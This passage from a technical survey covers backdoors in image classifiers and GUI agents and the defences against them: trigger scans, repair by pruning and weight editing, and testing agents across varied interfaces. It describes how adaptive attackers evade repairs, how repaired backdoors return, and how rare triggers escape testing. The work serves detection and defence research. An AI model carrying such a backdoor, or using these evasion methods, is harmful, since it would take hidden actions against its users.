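| WaNet (warp) | 26% | 54% | 90% | 88% |
| Trigger that varies by image | 44% | 74% | 76% | 84% |
| Clean-label attack | 0% | 4% | 30% | 76% |
| Patch for one source class, with some correct labels | 48% | 66% | 40% | 70% |

The attacks used poisoning rates close to the lowest that still produced a working backdoor (0.1% for the patch), so these results are harsher than most published ones. Each figure comes from ten models scanned five times, so differences of a few points mean little. False alarms are the more serious problem for Neural Cleanse. On a 40-class set of small ImageNet photographs, it flagged 90% of clean models, and adding CSO lowered this only to 72%. MMBD with CSO flagged 12% of them.

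An attacker who knows about CSO could choose a trigger that resembles the target class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested this with small crops of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target. At the strongest blend, the similarity between the trigger's features and those of real dogs was 0.64, close to the 0.67 among real dogs. MMBD with CSO still identified the backdoor 90% of the time, down from 100% for fainter blends. Yang, Miller and Kesidis also report good results against Adaptive-Blend, an attack by Qi and colleagues that mixes poisoned and clean representations. In both tests the attacker only poisoned the data. An attacker who controls the training could add CSO's penalty to the loss, which would be a harder test.

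### Why label scans do not carry over to GUI agents

Neural Cleanse needs a list of possible targets, which would be very long for a GUI agent. A phone screenshot of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels contains about 2.6 million points where an agent could tap. At the 14.6 seconds per label that Wang and colleagues measured on a small face-recognition network, testing each point would take more than a year. A coarse grid would shorten the search, but a vision-language model is far slower to run than that network. The attacker might also want the agent to type a particular web address, which a search over tap points would not cover.

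Luo and colleagues considered eight defences against their notification backdoor. They ruled out four scans, Neural Cleanse, MMBD, MOTH and ABS, because they require a list of targets. They ruled out a fifth defence, MNTD, because it needs too much compute. It trains thousands of clean and backdoored models to learn how the two kinds differ, which they estimate would take more than 1,000 times as long as fine-tuning one agent with 7 billion parameters. At about two GPU-hours per fine-tuning run, that is over 2,000 GPU-hours. They ran only the remaining three defences, which repair a model without scanning it, although they write in their abstract that the attack circumvents eight.

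The argument against scanning is strong for clicks and typed text but weaker for simple commands. The agents that Luo and colleagues attacked choose from ten types of action, and several, such as "go to the home screen" and "task completed", need no further details. A defender could search for the smallest pattern that forces each of these actions. But the scan might also flag clean agents, since a small "Order confirmed" message is a good reason to declare a shopping task complete.

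The grounding attack by Ye and colleagues would escape even that search, because its click target moves with the patch. A defender could look instead for a patch that attracts clicks wherever it appears. But Aichberger and colleagues found image patches that can control even agents without a backdoor, so finding such a patch would be little evidence of a backdoor without a clean agent for comparison.

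### Repair by retraining and pruning

Repair is much easier when the trigger is known. Wang and colleagues stamped the pattern from their scan on a fifth of the images in a small clean dataset, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned each classifier for one epoch. This reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 6.7% on all six models. Fine-tuning on the clean images alone left the rate above 93% on the four models backdoored through data poisoning.

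Clean images contain no trigger, so fine-tuning on them gives the model no direct reason to stop responding to one. It can weaken a backdoor only as a side effect of changing the weights. Two older methods try to make those changes more selective:

- Fine-Pruning (2018) runs the model on clean examples and removes the neurons that are least active, on the theory that some of them respond only to the trigger. It then fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy.
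- Neural Attention Distillation, or NAD (2021), fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and uses it as a teacher. It then trains the original to match the teacher's internal maps of where the image produces the strongest activity, as well as the correct answers. If fine-tuning has weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, the original should learn the weaker response.

If a backdoor shares neurons with ordinary tasks, pruning either misses it or damages the model. Wang and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning quickly reduced accuracy on traffic signs. NAD depends on a teacher model that may still have the backdoor.

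Luo and colleagues tried all three repairs on an agent with three notification icons as triggers. The table gives their estimates of training cost, converted to GPU-hours.

| Repair | Correct steps on clean screens | Attack success | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.25% | 90.19% | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 73.91% | 86.42% | 2 GPU-hours |
| Fine-Pruning | 70.00% | 88.87% | 4 GPU-hours |
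| NAD | 73.40% | 89.20% | 6 GPU-hours |

Clean fine-tuning worked best, but the attack still kept more than 95% of its original success rate. Fine-tuning also improved the agent's ordinary performance, so a user who checked only clean accuracy would think the repair had worked.

For the grounding attack, the effect of fine-tuning on clean data depends on which part of the model contains the backdoor. When Ye and colleagues poisoned only the language part, fine-tuning on clean grounding data equal to 30% of the original training set reduced attack success from 80% to 40%. When they poisoned only the part that processes images, even clean data equal to 50% of the training set had little effect.

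Clean fine-tuning on two sets of phone tasks gave a similar split. Afterwards, the attack success rates in the smaller model were 16.8% and 8.8% with the backdoor in the language part, and 74.3% and 75.4% with it in the image part. In the larger model, a backdoor in the language part also survived fairly well, with success rates of 50.0% and 60.9%. Someone who downloads a model doesn't know which part an attacker has poisoned, so they can't predict how well the backdoor will survive fine-tuning.

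### Removing directions from the weights

OrthoPurify, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026, repairs vision-language models by editing the weights directly. It assumes that the user can also download the model's starting point, the public weights from before the suspect fine-tuning. The method relies on an observation about how fine-tuning changes those weights. Most of the main directions of change were similar with and without poisoned data, but a few appeared only with poisoned data. OrthoPurify finds and deletes those few:

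1. For each weight matrix, it subtracts the public weights W₀ from the suspect weights W_s, which gives the update ΔW = W_s − W₀.
2. It finds the ten strongest input directions of ΔW, using singular value decomposition, and stores them as the columns of a matrix V_s.
3. It fine-tunes the public weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples and stores the ten strongest directions of that update in V_c.
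4. It measures the angles θ between the two sets of directions by decomposing their product: V_sᵀV_c = P · diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θ₁₀) · Qᵀ.
5. It collects the directions with angles above 50° in a matrix D = V_s P_I, where P_I contains the matching columns of P. It then removes them from the update: W_repaired = W_s − ΔW · D · Dᵀ.

An angle near 0° means the suspect update and the clean one share a direction, while an angle near 90° means the direction is almost absent from the clean update.

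In an invented example of the last step, a layer takes three inputs, and ΔW has the rows (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Its two directions are input 1 and input 3. If the clean update's directions are inputs 1 and 2, the angles are 0° and 90°, so D contains only input 3. The projection leaves (4, 0, 0) unchanged and turns (0, 0, 3) into (0, 0, 0), so the layer keeps what it learned about input 1 but loses its new response to input 3.

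The method needs only the directions, which settle early, so eight training steps are enough, even though they are far too few to produce a good model. Within two steps, the method identified almost the same suspicious directions as it did with a fully trained clean model, with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with backdoors in the adapter that connects the image encoder to the language model. They compared clean fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP. ANP prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights, and CLP prunes channels with unusually large weights. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the six attacks.

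| Repair | LLaVA, captions | Qwen3-VL, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82–100% | 96–100% | 92–100% | 97–100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 28–98% | 5–96% | 88–99% | 0–94% |
| Fine-Pruning | 1–87% | 1–97% | 0–98% | 0–100% |
| ANP | 9–86% | 96–100% | 0–99% | 95–100% |
| CLP | 1–60% | 94–100% | 4–94% | 93–100% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The older repairs sometimes work, but a user who doesn't know the attack can't predict when. Some repairs that stopped the attack also ruined the model. Clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of one overlay attack on Qwen3-VL to 0.2%, but the model's score on clean questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

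OrthoPurify took 46 seconds on one GPU in a test on LLaVA, and usually preserved or improved performance on clean inputs. But one repair lowered LLaVA's score on clean questions from 70.18 to 61.39. Applying the method to a LLaVA model with no backdoor lowered the score from 71.03 to 66.93, so repairing every download as a precaution would sometimes degrade a model that didn't need repair.

The choice of directions matters more than their number. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues removed the same number of directions, chosen at random from the ten strongest, average attack success across the six attacks ranged from 37% to 71%. OrthoPurify also worked against backdoors that they had trained into the whole model. For a backdoor in the image encoder alone, it reduced attack success from 96.88% to 6.84%, compared with the 2.73% of clean images that produced the attacker's output.

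The default settings fail against an attacker who knows the method. Yang, Zhou and colleagues trained a patch backdoor with a penalty for changing the weights outside the clean directions. Over a range of penalty strengths, after a repair with the 50° threshold, the attack still succeeded between 91.4% and 96.1% of the time. With a 30° threshold it succeeded up to 25.0% of the time, and with a 20° threshold it never succeeded. With stronger penalties, the backdoor stopped working even without a repair. The defender could use 20° from the start, but in these tests that lowered the clean caption score by up to 8.5 points.

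Yang, Zhou and colleagues did not test OrthoPurify on GUI agents. The result for the image encoder is encouraging, since the grounding attack by Ye and colleagues is hardest to remove there. But learning to point at a patch is much like learning to point at a button, so the two skills may change the weights in similar directions, and the angles could be too small to separate them. The method also can't help if the public starting weights already contain the backdoor, because subtracting those weights removes the backdoor from the update being inspected.

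### Backdoors that return after repair

A repaired model with an attack success rate near zero may still contain most of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) showed this for image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They took repaired models that had passed the usual test and fine-tuned them for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. Attack success returned to an average of about 82% in models repaired with ANP and about 85% in those repaired with FST, a method based on fine-tuning. Models that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same training, so the repaired models must have kept something from their earlier training.

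Models repaired with the attacker's actual trigger and correct labels behaved much more like clean ones. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, the extra training raised their attack success rate only from 1.34% to 2.22%. Repair with a trigger recovered by a label scan gave less protection, even though the attack success rate was low at first.

Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors by adding a faint computed pattern to images that already contained the trigger, leaving the repaired weights unchanged. This raised attack success by an average of 66 percentage points on five kinds of repaired model but had little effect on clean models. Patterns computed for one repair worked less well on models repaired in other ways, with an average success rate of 32.1%.

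To explain the difference, they mixed the weights of each backdoored model W₀ with those of its repaired version W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

At t = 1 the mixture is entirely the repaired model, and lowering t increases the backdoored model's share. With ordinary repairs, attack success had risen above 20% by the time that share reached half. With the repair based on the true trigger, attack success stayed low until the share passed 80%. Ordinary repairs apparently stop as soon as the attack fails, when a little training can still undo them.

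Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the model further away. At each training step it computes the correction at a point partway back to the backdoored model,

W̃ = W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

and applies that correction to the current weights W. The distance ρ controls how far back it looks. After the same five epochs of extra training, average attack success was between 3.7% and 5.0% on CIFAR-10 and 7.48% on Tiny-ImageNet, where one attack recovered to 14.26%. Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 73.10% to 68.23%. PAM needs an approximate trigger from a label scan, so it runs into the same obstacle as Neural Cleanse on a GUI agent.

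Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA in 2026, using 10 to 500 new poisoned examples. Models repaired with Fine-Pruning or CLP regained a high attack success rate after as few as 50 examples, while those repaired with OrthoPurify relearned the backdoor substantially more slowly. OrthoPurify also left at most 17% of the weight change along the suspicious directions, compared with at least 93% for the other methods.

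Measuring what remains of a backdoor and how quickly the model relearns it gives better evidence of removal than a low attack success rate alone, but both tests have weaknesses here. OrthoPurify is designed to delete the directions that the first test measures, so it was bound to do well on that test. The relearning test did not include a model that had never contained a backdoor, so it is unclear whether the repaired model relearned slowly because the backdoor was gone or because only part of it was left.

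The risk of a backdoor returning is greatest for developers who keep training a repaired model on outside data, as many builders of GUI agents do. They can't run these relearning tests without the trigger. For a classifier, a pattern recovered by Neural Cleanse might be a rough substitute, but agent developers have no comparable way to get one. If the original public weights are available and trustworthy, developers can train a new agent from them on clean data. This avoids the risk that a repair left part of the backdoor behind, but it requires collecting enough clean data to replace the suspect fine-tuning.

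## How interface changes affect agents without a backdoor

Someone who cannot scan or repair an agent's weights can still test how the agent behaves when the screen changes. Interface variation means harmless changes to a screen that leave the user's task and its correct outcome the same. A tester gives the agent one task on several versions of an interface and compares the results. Most of the changes fall along five axes:

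| Axis | Example | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Theme and contrast | Dark mode replaces light mode | Text and icon edges become harder to make out |
| Resolution and zoom | A user sets the browser to 70% zoom | Buttons shrink and move |
| Font | A user chooses larger text or another typeface | Labels wrap, or the agent misreads them |
| Layout | A redesign moves the search box | The agent clicks where the box used to be |
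| Content that differs between users | Two customers have different order histories | The agent picks a similar item from the list |

Suppose a shop restyles its website and a downloaded agent starts clicking the wrong button. How strongly the owner should suspect a backdoor depends on how often a clean agent would make the same mistake:

odds of a backdoor after the failure = odds before × P(failure if backdoored) / P(failure if clean)

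If backdoored agents failed on 30% of restyled pages and clean agents on 15%, a single failure would double the odds that an agent has a backdoor. An owner who had put the probability at 1% would raise it to about 2%. On pages without the trigger, however, the two failure rates should be nearly equal, so the owner would learn almost nothing from a failure.

The tester also has to separate the effect of the interface from the agent's ordinary inconsistency. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, point out that an agent can complete a task in one run and fail in the next with nothing changed. The tester therefore needs more than one run on each version of the interface.

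### Many versions of the same app

For *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six working apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. Researchers can create thousands of versions by editing text files that control the apps' appearance and content. The main experiment used eight versions: the default, a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read script font, German text, long descriptions, and two that go beyond harmless variation (misleading descriptions and adversarial text).

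Seven agents attempted fifteen short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. A run counted as a success only if the app ended in exactly the intended state.

On tasks that Kimi-VL, a small open model, completed in at least one version of the interface, its average success rate ranged from 63% in the best version to 4% in the worst. Over all tasks, its success rate was 29% with the black-and-white theme and 2% in German. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open agent that works from screenshots alone, had a success rate of 41% with the default interface and 42% in German, but 5% with the dark theme.

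Ullrich and colleagues suggest that low contrast may explain the dark theme's effect, but their test of three screen resolutions makes that explanation look incomplete. The table gives UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rates in this test.

| Resolution | Default | Dark theme | Black and white | Script font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% | 64% | 76% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% | 52% | 70% |
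| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% | 42% | 42% |

The highest resolution gives the best results for three of the versions but very poor results for the dark theme. The dark theme does almost no harm at 1280 × 720, although its colours are the same. A tester who tried the dark theme only at 1280 × 720, and the higher resolution only with the default theme, would miss the problem.

### Same average, different spread

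In an invented example of what a benchmark that uses only one version of an app can miss, two agents attempt the same task many times in four versions.

| Agent | Default | Large text | New layout | Dark theme | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 95% | 90% | 50% | 5% | 60% |

A benchmark that uses only the default version would rank B far ahead of A. Repeating the runs would not correct this, because B is also more consistent within that version. If each run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent with success rate p has a score variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for A and 0.05 for B.

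With runs from all four versions, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within versions + variance of the versions' success rates

For A, this is 0.24 + 0 = 0.24. For B, it is 0.109 + 0.131 = 0.24. The totals match because both agents succeed 60% of the time overall. But more than half of B's variance comes from the choice of version, and B would be almost useless to a user who keeps the dark theme on.

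Ullrich and colleagues found that the standard deviation of success for Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS was more than twice as large across interface versions as within a fixed version.

The larger proprietary models were steadier on average. GPT-4o's success rate stayed between 78% and 84% in all eight versions, and Claude 4 Sonnet's between 69% and 82%. Both also received the browser's accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on the page. Changing the colours does not necessarily affect this list, so the models' steadiness is weak evidence of how well they read unfamiliar screens.

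Averages can also hide large differences between interface versions on a single task. Claude 4 Sonnet forwarded a message correctly in 20% of runs with the dark theme and 100% with long descriptions. But chance could account for much of this difference, because each figure comes from few runs. GPT-4o's scores on the same task are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests at most about 14 runs per version.

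### Zoom, style and the wording of instructions

Whole tasks make it hard to tell whether an agent misread the screen or planned badly. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, tested visual grounding alone. They took 390 steps from archived web pages and rendered each page in four ways:

- The original page.
- A restyled page, with a different visual style and shuffled buttons.
- The page at 70% zoom.
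- The page with text about 20% smaller.

After each change, their software located the target again and updated the correct answer, and people checked every example. Each page also came with a direct instruction, which names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and a relational instruction, which describes where it is ("Click on the button above 'Email'").

The three models they tested all derive from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows how often each clicked inside the target.

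| Model | Direct, original | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |

The paper's headline result, a drop of 27 to 56 percentage points, comes from switching to relational instructions on unchanged pages. It shows that these models are poor at spatial relations, not that they are fragile when screens change. Zoom caused a smaller drop of 3 to 8 points.

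Wang and colleagues attribute the zoom effect to models memorising where elements usually appear, and describe cases in which a model clicked the target's old position. Smaller targets may also contribute, since a button at 70% zoom covers 49% of its original area and a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss it.

Restyling had almost no net effect on accuracy, yet it changed whether the model hit the target in 698 of 4,680 comparisons, or 14.9%. In 378 of these a correct click became wrong, and in 320 a wrong click became correct. Zoom changed the outcome in a similar share of comparisons, 15.5%, but correct clicks became wrong twice as often as wrong clicks became correct.

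The 14.9% of outcomes that changed matter more to someone looking for backdoors than the small change in accuracy. A tester who restyled 100 pages and treated every changed outcome as suspicious would flag about 15 pages, even with a clean model of this kind. Smaller text also changed about 11% of outcomes, but no model's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount.

### Interruptions and misleading elements

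In everyday use, screens also change while an agent is working. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested 42 kinds of disturbance on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. These included ordinary interface variation, such as a different font size or a rotated screen, interruptions, such as an incoming call, and deceptive elements, such as a fake search bar.

The study compared seven agent frameworks, which show a model the screen and carry out its actions. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the other six ran on GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted every task three times on clean screens and three times on disturbed ones. A task counted as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

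| Framework | Solved, clean | Solved, disturbed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer (web) | 85.6% | 71.4% | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager (web) | 31.3% | 17.9% | 42.9% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | 40.0% | 25.7% | 35.8% |
| AppAgent (phone) | 40.0% | 8.6% | 78.6% |

The smallest relative drop among the seven was 13.8%. The phone results are based on few tasks, and AppAgent's fall from 40.0% to 8.6% was a fall from 14 of 35 tasks to 3. The two phone agents used the same model and did equally well on clean screens, so the software around the model seems to matter a great deal.

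Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds understates the harm a user would experience. If a disturbance lowered the chance of success per attempt from 80% to 50%, and attempts were independent, the share of tasks counted as solved would fall only from 99.2% to 87.5%.

Visual disturbances did the least damage, with a relative drop of 16.0%, compared with 35.3% for delays and interruptions. But they changed the agents' routes the most. Wu and colleagues measured this with

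action difference = (steps replaced + steps deleted + steps added) / steps in the clean run

The difference between two runs is the number of edits needed to turn the clean run into the disturbed run, divided by the number of steps in the clean run, so four edits to a five-step run give 0.8. The average was 1.15 for visual disturbances. Across all disturbances, it was still 0.81 when the agent completed the task in both runs. Some of this difference probably isn't caused by the disturbances, because an agent can also take different routes in two runs on the same clean screen. A monitor that treats an unusual sequence of clicks as a sign of tampering could therefore flag many tasks that agents without a backdoor completed successfully.

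The disturbances also led to unsafe actions. The share of runs without an unsafe action or consequence fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent.

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks with seven common kinds of anomaly, such as login pages, advertisements and lost connections, which a test of themes and layouts would miss. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.61% of normal tasks and 4.73% of those with anomalies. The two sets contain different tasks, so the anomalies may not explain the whole gap.

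*WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the appearance of desktop apps fixed and changed the starting point, for example by opening a menu or completing part of the task in advance. The best agent, which used GPT-5.1, solved 41.0% of tasks with altered starts. Its results by category imply that it solved about 68% with the original starts. When an agent fails after a change of theme, the cause may therefore be something else that changed at the same time, such as a menu left open.

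### The same request from different users

Two people can use the same app, theme and phone and still see different screens, because their messages, orders and recommendations differ. Park, Shim and Gong isolated this effect in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (October 2026). They filled ten apps with content based on ten invented user profiles, then gave six open agents 120 tasks for each user. In half of the tasks, the target was an item every user had, and in the other half, it came from the user's own content.

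The agents completed 50.0% of tasks on average. But each agent completed only 16.7% to 25.8% of the tasks for all ten users.

The second result may make the effect of content look larger than it is. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success for each user would complete a task for all ten only 35% of the time, even if their screens were identical. The average success rate for each user is a better measure of the effect of content, and it ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%. For targets that every user had, with identical instructions, the highest and lowest rates differed by 6.94 percentage points.

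Park and colleagues also divided each task into subgoals. The share of subgoals the agents achieved was 7.0 to 15.4 percentage points lower on screens with personal content than on screens that look the same for everyone. The screens with personal content often contain long lists and feeds, which may be harder to use whoever owns the phone.

The errors are more direct evidence that the content was the cause. One agent opened a post with a title similar to the requested one instead of scrolling further. Another chose the wrong video from a personalised list although the right one was visible. Both instructions had named the target exactly. A developer who tests an agent only on a demonstration account would see few such mistakes, and might suspect a backdoor when a customer reports them.

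### Whether newer models do better

Most of the detailed evidence about themes, zoom and personal content comes from open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. Newer and larger models complete far more tasks. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,910 short web tasks, each built around one element such as a date picker or a slider. Theme, spacing, layout and scale varied from task to task. Working from screenshots alone, Gemini 3 Flash passed 85.4% of tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 83.8%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B passed 12.6%, although it ran in different software.

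A model with a high average over varied tasks probably doesn't collapse with the dark theme as UI-TARS did, provided that theme appears often enough. But the average doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer on two versions of one screen, because each task has its own design. A model that fails only 15% of the time could still fail mostly on cluttered pages. Guan and colleagues found that agents given only screenshots did worse than agents that also had the accessibility tree, and that the gap was larger on cluttered and tightly spaced pages.

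The RealGUINoise results are the best evidence that the problem persists in newer models, because every framework lost performance with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. But the results cover much more than harmless changes, and models released since then may do better. A tester would need to measure the baseline failure rate again for each new model, because an old rate could make a tampered agent look normal.

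### Whether training on varied screens helps

If an agent handled harmless changes well, its remaining failures would be more informative. Wang and colleagues found that training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on many versions of each screen, the obvious way to build such an agent, made it slightly worse. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, in this case equal in number to 0.042% of the original weights.

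Wang and colleagues found that none of their mixtures of restyled, zoomed and small-text pages improved average accuracy. Training on more data made accuracy worse. After about 25,000 examples, the model's accuracy on zoomed pages with direct instructions fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. The same amount of ordinary data from five public datasets also reduced accuracy, so the varied screens were probably not the main problem. The researchers suspect the training method, which taught the model to copy correct answers and gave it little capacity to learn anything new.

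Park and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and learns from the results. They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on demonstrations. Their method, RePAIR, then has the model attempt a task twice on each of two users' phones and compares the four attempts. Attempt j receives the score

Aⱼ = average over subgoals k of (rⱼₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

where rⱼₖ is 1 if the attempt achieved subgoal k and 0 otherwise, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation over the four attempts. Only subgoals on screens with personal content count. If three attempts achieve a task's only such subgoal and one fails, the scores are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so training strongly discourages whatever the fourth attempt did. A subgoal that all four achieve, or all four miss, contributes nothing.

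| Training | Tasks completed | Tasks completed for all ten users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 22.5% |
| Demonstrations | 55.1% | 20.0% |
| Demonstrations, then RePAIR | 64.5% | 27.5% |

Demonstrations improved the model's average performance but not its consistency across users, whereas RePAIR improved both. Raising the number of training users from one to eight added 8.6 to 9.7 points to the success rate, so variety seems to have helped. The ten test users were new to the model but used the same ten apps as the training users, so the gains may not extend to a new theme or a redesigned app.

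In *AgentHijack* (2026), Sun, Zhu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the agent. They applied nine disruptions, including pop-ups and changes of resolution, to 369 desktop tasks, and trained the agent on attempts made under different disruptions. They report better performance across all the disruptions. Their finished system also has an onlooker, a second role for the model that summarises earlier steps and checks the environment for errors, so the training may account for only part of the improvement.

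These results don't contradict the failure Wang and colleagues reported, because the successful methods changed more than the screens. Adapter size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since RePAIR also trained only a small number of added weights, equal to about 0.2% of the model's total. The way the model learns may matter more. GTA1's developers applied reinforcement learning to UI-TARS-1.5, and the resulting model scored 65.8% on relational instructions, compared with 35.0% for the original. Nobody has yet compared copying and reinforcement learning on the same set of varied screens to measure how much each contributes to the improvement.

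## Whether testing across interfaces exposes or disables a backdoor

A developer might test an agent with many themes, sizes and layouts to try to reveal a backdoor before deployment, while a user might vary the screen as the agent works to try to stop the trigger from having any effect. Testing can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor still works on the altered screen, whereas varying the screen protects the user only if the backdoor fails. A backdoor that works on 40% of altered screens would probably show up after a few tests that included the trigger, but it would still be too dangerous to leave in an agent.

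### The chance of meeting the trigger

For a test to reveal a backdoor, the trigger has to appear on the test screen, the backdoor has to fire, and the tester has to recognise the result as more than an ordinary mistake. The chance that a single test does all this is

P(reveal) = P(trigger appears) × P(backdoor fires, if the trigger appears) × P(tester recognises it, if the backdoor fires)

The first factor is usually the smallest. Suppose that a trigger occurs on one ordinary screen in a million. The chance that at least one of 10,000 randomly chosen screens contains it is

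1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 3 million screens. Running an agent on that many is feasible, since it would take about 23 days on one GPU at 0.65 seconds per step, the speed Kou and colleagues measured for a small agent. Collecting 3 million different screens is harder, and an attacker can easily choose a rarer trigger. The patch of random noise that Ye and colleagues used might never turn up by chance. They point out that an attacker could put the patch in a product picture, a profile picture or a video thumbnail, so a trigger absent from every random test could still appear every day on one shopping site.

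Adding themes barely changes these odds. Showing 1,000 screens in ten themes each produces 10,000 test images, but a product photo that lacks the trigger in the light theme will also lack it in the dark theme. The chance of including the trigger is therefore still about 0.1%, the same as for 1,000 screens in one theme. The extra themes could help if one of the screens contains the trigger. If the backdoor fired on 39% of renderings, independently, ten renderings would give a 99% chance of seeing it fire at least once.

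The exception is a change that happens to produce the trigger. *BATT* (2022) describes an attack on image classifiers in which the trigger is a spatial transformation of the whole image with a particular setting. A GUI agent could in principle have a backdoor that responds to dark mode or to 70% zoom. Testing at 70% zoom might expose the zoom backdoor immediately, while testing at 80% might miss it.

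A tester is more likely to expose a backdoor by trying many of the triggers an attacker might choose. The triggers in the attack by Luo and colleagues are icons of popular apps, including TikTok, WeChat and Gmail, so a set of notifications from 50 popular apps would probably include several of them. Other icons might also expose the backdoor, since harmless notifications set off an unwanted action in 11% to 25% of cases when the agent had up to nine triggers. If these errors were independent, ten harmless notifications would have a 69% to 94% chance of setting off at least one unwanted action.

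A tester could also plausibly include the triggers for SlowBA, the time-wasting backdoor by Li and colleagues. On desktop and phone screens, the triggers are notices about a restart or a security update. On websites, the trigger is a request to show notifications, with the site's name in it. Li and colleagues chose familiar messages so that users would not be suspicious, but such messages are also more likely to appear in a test.

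### Varied screens without a trigger

An experiment by Kou and colleagues gives some idea of what a tester would see without the trigger. They tested whether harmless changes cause false alarms in IDEA, which checks how strongly the instruction and individual parts of the screen control the agent. They used two backdoored agents, one trained with a fixed patch and the other with the grounding attack, and altered 500 clean steps in six ways.

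| Change to the screenshot | Correct actions, patch agent | IDEA alarms, patch agent | Correct actions, grounding agent | IDEA alarms, grounding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 0.9% | 86.0% | 0.8% |
| No resizing | 52.4% | 0.5% | 53.6% | 0.5% |
| Random noise | 84.2% | 0.8% | 85.0% | 0.9% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 85.2% | 0.9% | 85.0% | 0.9% |
| Inverted colours | 85.0% | 0.9% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
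| Harmless icon | 85.2% | 0.7% | 85.2% | 0.6% |
| Harmless banner | 86.0% | 0.8% | 85.8% | 0.9% |

IDEA raised an alarm on 0.5% to 0.9% of the altered steps, compared with 0.8% to 0.9% of the unaltered ones. This is encouraging, but Kou and colleagues say the result does not show how IDEA would perform on new apps, themes or layouts. For instance, inverting the colours turns photos into negatives, which an ordinary dark theme does not do.

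The agents' behaviour matters more for testing. Under each change, they took the attacker's action on at most 2 of the 500 steps, as they did without any change. A tester could have run all 6,000 altered steps and seen almost no sign of either backdoor. The only alarming result, the drop in accuracy without resizing, would have misled the tester. It occurred because Kou and colleagues had trained the agents on resized screenshots, so the agents did badly on images of a different size.

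### Recognising a backdoor when it fires

When a trigger appears in a test and the agent presses the wrong button, the tester still has to rule out the ordinary brittleness that clean agents also show. A repeated pattern is much better evidence than a single mistake. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 18 of 20 unrelated screens with an icon, but on only 3 of the same 20 screens without it. The theme and difficulty of the tasks can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both sets. The tester should then show the same pairs of screens to an agent known to be clean, because some images, such as a persuasive pop-up, can mislead a clean agent too.

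The tester also needs to record more than whether each task succeeded. The same icon should keep producing the same action in the notification attack, while clicks in the grounding attack land in different places but always on the patch. SlowBA may leave the final click correct, so the tester would have to record the response's length or duration.

### Moving and altering triggers in image classifiers

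Both uses of interface variation depend on how often a backdoor still activates when its trigger looks different. Researchers first examined this in image classifiers. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor triggered by a 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels reduced the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Dimming its lighter pixels also weakened the attack, but brightening them did not.

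A user doesn't know where the trigger is, so Li, Zhai and colleagues proposed transforming the whole image before it reaches the model. They tried mirroring the image and introduced ShrinkPad, a purifier that shrinks and pads it. They then strengthened the attacks by randomly mirroring, shrinking and padding the poisoned images during training, so that the model learned the trigger in many positions and sizes. The table shows attack success rates on one of their two networks.

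| Attack | No defence | Mirrored | ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
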